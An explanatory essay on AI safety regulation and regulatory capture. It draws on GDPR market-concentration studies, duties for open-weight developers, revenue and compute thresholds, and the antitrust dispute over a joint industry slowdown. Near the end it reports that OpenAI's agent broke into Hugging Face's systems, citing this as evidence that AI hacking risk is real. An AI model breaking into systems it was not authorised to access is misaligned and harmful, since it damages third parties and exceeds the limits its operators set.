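Lawmakers can also favour a company by writing its existing methods into law. Anthropic already keeps 30 days of traffic from its most capable models. If a law required every developer to do the same, Anthropic would have little to change, while OpenAI would have to give up its plan to detect misuse without storing customers' data. A law that set how much misuse a developer must detect would allow both methods. Lawmakers can favour one method unintentionally, since most experts on monitoring AI work for the companies that do it.

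**Regulatory capture** happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that a few companies will organise and lobby for a rule that earns each of them millions, even if it harms the public, because the millions of customers who pay for it lose too little each to organise against it. He also argued that companies with enough political power will often use it to keep newcomers out. Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where more farmers had trucks, and where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

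The theory predicts who will lobby, but it can't show that a particular safety rule came from lobbying or that the public would be better off without that rule.

### What happened after the GDPR

Some of the best measurements of how a protective rule affects competition come from privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, limits what companies can do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of global revenue. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied how the GDPR affected the vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics, hosting and social media buttons.

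Researchers repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, through a connection that appeared to come from France, and recorded which vendors' servers each site contacted. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the sites' use of vendors had fallen by 15 percent. Concentration in the vendor market had risen by 17 percent, because sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, especially Google and Facebook.

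A vendor can gain market share this way while losing customers. If a vendor with 60 sites loses 5 and its only rival, with 40 sites, loses 10, total use falls by 15 percent but the larger vendor's share rises from 60 to about 65 percent.

| | One week after the GDPR | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of all vendors | Down 15% | Back to the old level |
| Concentration, all vendors | Up 17% | Back to the old level |
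| Use of advertising vendors | Down 24% | Down 6% |
| Concentration, advertising vendors | Up 25.3% | Up 6.3% |

The short-run figures are more reliable. Three-quarters of the drop came within two days of the deadline, so little else could have caused it. By December, other changes in a growing industry could have affected the numbers, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group. They also didn't observe prices, so the study doesn't show that websites paid more.

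In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that market concentration rose. Sites cut their connections to vendors even when their audiences were outside the EU and the privacy law didn't bind them.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. The GDPR covers businesses of every size, while the main AI safety laws put their heaviest duties on a few developers. Website owners also worried about their own liability under the GDPR, which gave them a reason to choose well-known vendors. A law that puts duties only on the model's developer gives customers less reason to do that. The GDPR would be a better guide to a law that made hospitals or banks liable for the AI they buy. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so the rebound may partly reflect weak enforcement. Lawmakers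 also wanted some of the fall in vendor use, since the GDPR was meant to reduce the sharing of personal data.

### Duties that open-weight developers can't meet

Some companies couldn't comply no matter how much they spent. A developer that has released a model's weights, for example, can't see who uses the model or take back the copies.

| Duty | Developer of a hosted model | Developer of an open-weight model | A version that both could meet |
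|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Can comply | Can comply | The same duty |
| Monitor users | Can comply on its own servers | Can't see most use | A duty on whoever hosts the model for others |
| Withdraw a dangerous model | Can do so in minutes | Can only stop new downloads from its own site | A trial period on the developer's servers before it releases the weights |
| Repair weak safeguards | Can update every user at once | Can only offer a new version | A test, before release, of whether users can remove the safeguards |

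California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down the AI models it covered. Open-source developers objected that they couldn't shut down copies in other people's hands, and lawmakers limited the duty to copies the developer controlled.

The alternatives in the table leave gaps. A duty on hosting companies wouldn't cover someone who runs a model on their own computers, and a trial period might miss a danger that attackers discover a year later. If a model could greatly help someone make a biological weapon, those gaps might justify forbidding the release of its weights, even though the ban would help companies with closed models. A law can still allow the release of harmless models by forbidding it only for models that test above a set level of dangerous ability.

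Even a duty to test can favour closed models. Without its safeguards, a hosted model may be just as dangerous as an open-weight one. But if the regulator gives credit for classifiers on the developer's server, the hosted model may pass while the open-weight model fails. That can be the right result, because users can't remove a classifier from the developer's server. The regulator should still measure how much misuse the classifiers stop before giving credit for them.

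Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed mandatory testing. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece, treats his plan as a route to regulatory capture and lists restrictions on open-source models first among its dangers. It compares the plan to letting makers of new drugs design an approval process too expensive for any generic drug to get through. But Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Amodei did not support a blanket ban on open-weight models. He wanted tighter controls on the chips and distillation that help Chinese companies build powerful ones.

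### Size thresholds and who should pay

Lawmakers can protect small firms by exempting them. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, imposes its heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A smaller company that uses more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model still has to publish basic information about it and report serious incidents. Amodei, answering the charge of regulatory capture in a post on X, slightly overstated the exemption when he said the law completely exempts companies below $500 million in revenue.

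The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bases its threshold on computing power instead of revenue. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, whoever trained it. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some documentation requirements, unless the model poses systemic risk.

A revenue threshold can exempt a small company with a dangerous model from the main duties. A computing threshold can include a small company, and it can exclude a dangerous model trained efficiently. Both kinds of threshold also create a sudden cost. If the $10 million duty started at $500 million in revenue, a company that grew from $499 million to $501 million would face a new cost of about 2 percent of its revenue.

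There is also a good case against exempting small firms. Suppose the firm with $50 million in sales has a model with a 1 percent annual chance of causing $5 billion of harm to strangers. The expected harm is $50 million a year, equal to the firm's sales. If the $10 million duty halves that risk, it prevents $25 million of expected harm and is worth its cost, even if the firm has to close. An exemption would make strangers subsidise the firm by bearing that risk. But if the chance of harm were one in 10,000, the duty would prevent only $250,000 of expected harm and would not be worth its cost, whoever paid for it.

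A government that wants both safety and new competitors could run the tests itself and charge small firms little or nothing. Taxpayers would then bear the fixed cost of testing, and small firms would still have to pass the tests.

### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

In 2026 some AI companies also asked for permission to agree on safety limits among themselves. In June Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explained why the company's lawyers might advise against a joint pause. Competitors that agree to limit what they produce risk a per se violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act, in which case a court would not consider their reasons. A company may lawfully pause alone, but others would overtake it. The promises and inspections needed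 to make a joint pause work would also prove that the companies had an agreement. Even under the rule of reason, the Supreme Court's ruling in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* would weaken the companies' safety defence.

Legal suspicion of such agreements has a sound economic basis. Two companies might each spend $10 billion a year on training models, mostly to take customers from each other. If both agree to spend half as much, each saves $5 billion and neither loses ground to the other. They would gain even if the danger they cited was real. Amodei argues that slowing only the best models hurts the leading companies, because everyone behind them can catch up. That is a good answer only if the limit doesn't also restrict the companies behind.

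In July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. In September Amodei called for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the next day its policy chief confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan (2026) describes how these statements became the basis of a case in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

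Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google on 18 September, accusing them of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. The consumers want triple damages and a court order. They argue that the companies made the agreement entirely in public, and that asking for a waiver showed the companies knew the legal risk. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and their complaint contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The consumers will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, since several companies can reach the same view separately.

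Constantin (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, declined to join the coordination, citing liability and competition. Meta isn't a defendant.

**The Banks and Schiff bill.** Two senators, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff, had introduced an exemption in July. Their *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect two kinds of cooperation:

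- Organisations could share information and assistance about serious AI security risks, such as theft of a model, help with weapons or loss of control over an AI system.
- They could also agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI to reduce those risks, if they first notified the Justice Department in writing.

In *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), the senators called the exemption "narrowly tailored" and presented it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. They said the exemption explicitly prohibited price-fixing, monopolisation and boycotts. But the clause that names those practices covers only the sharing of information. The clause doesn't mention agreements to delay or limit AI, and the senators also left these agreements out of their list of key provisions.

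Read literally, the second part could let several model providers agree to stop supplying any outside harness they hadn't approved, if they called this a limit on the "use" of AI. They would have to notify the Justice Department but wouldn't need its approval. The notice would stay secret, so an excluded toolmaker might never learn what it contained.

The bill contains real protections. Companies that were sued would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that any purpose other than security was insubstantial. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction by showing that the agreement would probably increase overall risk.

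The information-sharing part is much easier to support, because it would help companies catch misuse that spreads across several services. Supporters of the bill included Google and Gale Slater of the think tank American Compass, who accepted that sharing between rivals can threaten competition but thought the exemption was well crafted. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But Congress had not enacted any exemption when the consumers sued.

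Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that companies were sincere in asking for more regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits themselves. The administration called the request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging", according to the outlet's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The two requests don't contradict each other, since a company might want an agreement until Congress acts. But under a statute, elected lawmakers would set the limit instead of the companies. Felstead points out that this would largely remove the antitrust problem.

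Most of the experts whose anonymous answers appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special antitrust exemption. The most common view was that existing law can handle genuine safety cooperation, but guidance would help. Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. One expert warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the engineers' case in objecting to letting agencies weigh safety against competition at all. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

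Guidance from antitrust agencies would probably be enough for firms to share threat reports or run joint tests. It would protect a binding pause much less, because an agency's letter doesn't stop customers or states from suing. If a pause became necessary, Congress could order it directly or approve a particular agreement with public terms and an end date.

### Government control of releases

The US government already restricts some AI model releases without a general licensing law. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that officials improvised regulation twice in the summer of 2026 because they feared cyberattacks, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

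So far this unwritten system has burdened the leading companies most, but it could also keep newcomers out, because they can't design a product to meet an unpublished standard. When Anthropic lost Fable 5 for 19 days in June, it could still sell older models. A start-up with only one model would lose about 5 percent of a year's sales in that time, and might lose its customers for good.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, opposes a formal regulator, which he calls "a DMV for AI" after the American offices that issue driving licences. He expects long queues as models wait for approval, according to Fortune (2026). Such delays hurt a company with one product most. But a formal system could have published tests, deadlines and appeals, which would give a newcomer more certainty than informal contact with federal officials.

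Amodei has also supported a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an organisation like FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body could hire experts faster than a government agency. But its largest members could design the tests around their own methods, unless small firms, open-weight developers and outsiders had enough votes to stop them.

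### Benefit, motive and danger

When Amodei called for mandatory testing, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance and was using frightening scenarios as marketing. Critics often merge claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
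| The rule benefits established firms | Compliance costs by company size, and market shares and new entrants before and after | The firms support the rule |
| They sought it for that reason | Internal messages, or opposition to a cheaper rule that protects people equally well | The rule benefits them |
| The danger is invented | Independent tests that should find the danger and don't, or proof that a company faked its results | The firms had a selfish motive |

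Researchers could test the first claim for AI by repeating Johnson and colleagues' study with AI models, recording which ones thousands of businesses use before and after a law takes effect. They would not need to know executives' motives.

Motive is harder to establish. Amodei says Anthropic objected to SB 1047's threshold because it was lower than $500 million, whereas a company trying to burden small rivals would have wanted a low threshold. This is useful but limited evidence in Anthropic's favour, because its closest rivals are far above $500 million and it gave up little by sparing small firms. Fable 5's hidden limit on AI research counts against the company, because the limit held back other developers while Anthropic's own researchers kept full access. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".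 That claim about motive could be true even if a slowdown would save lives.

There is good evidence against the third claim, at least for cyberattacks. OpenAI's agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which saw the attack and had no reason to advertise OpenAI's models. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Lawmakers, who have their own laws to defend but no market share to gain, cited AI agents hacking real companies as a warning in New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

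Evidence of one danger doesn't establish the others that a company mentions. A break-in by an AI agent is a reason to test models for hacking ability, but it provides little evidence about whether a small open-weight model could help someone make a virus. If the danger is real but the rule favours large firms, lawmakers can keep the protection and change who pays for it or which methods satisfy the rule. If tests show the danger doesn't exist, lawmakers should repeal the rule.
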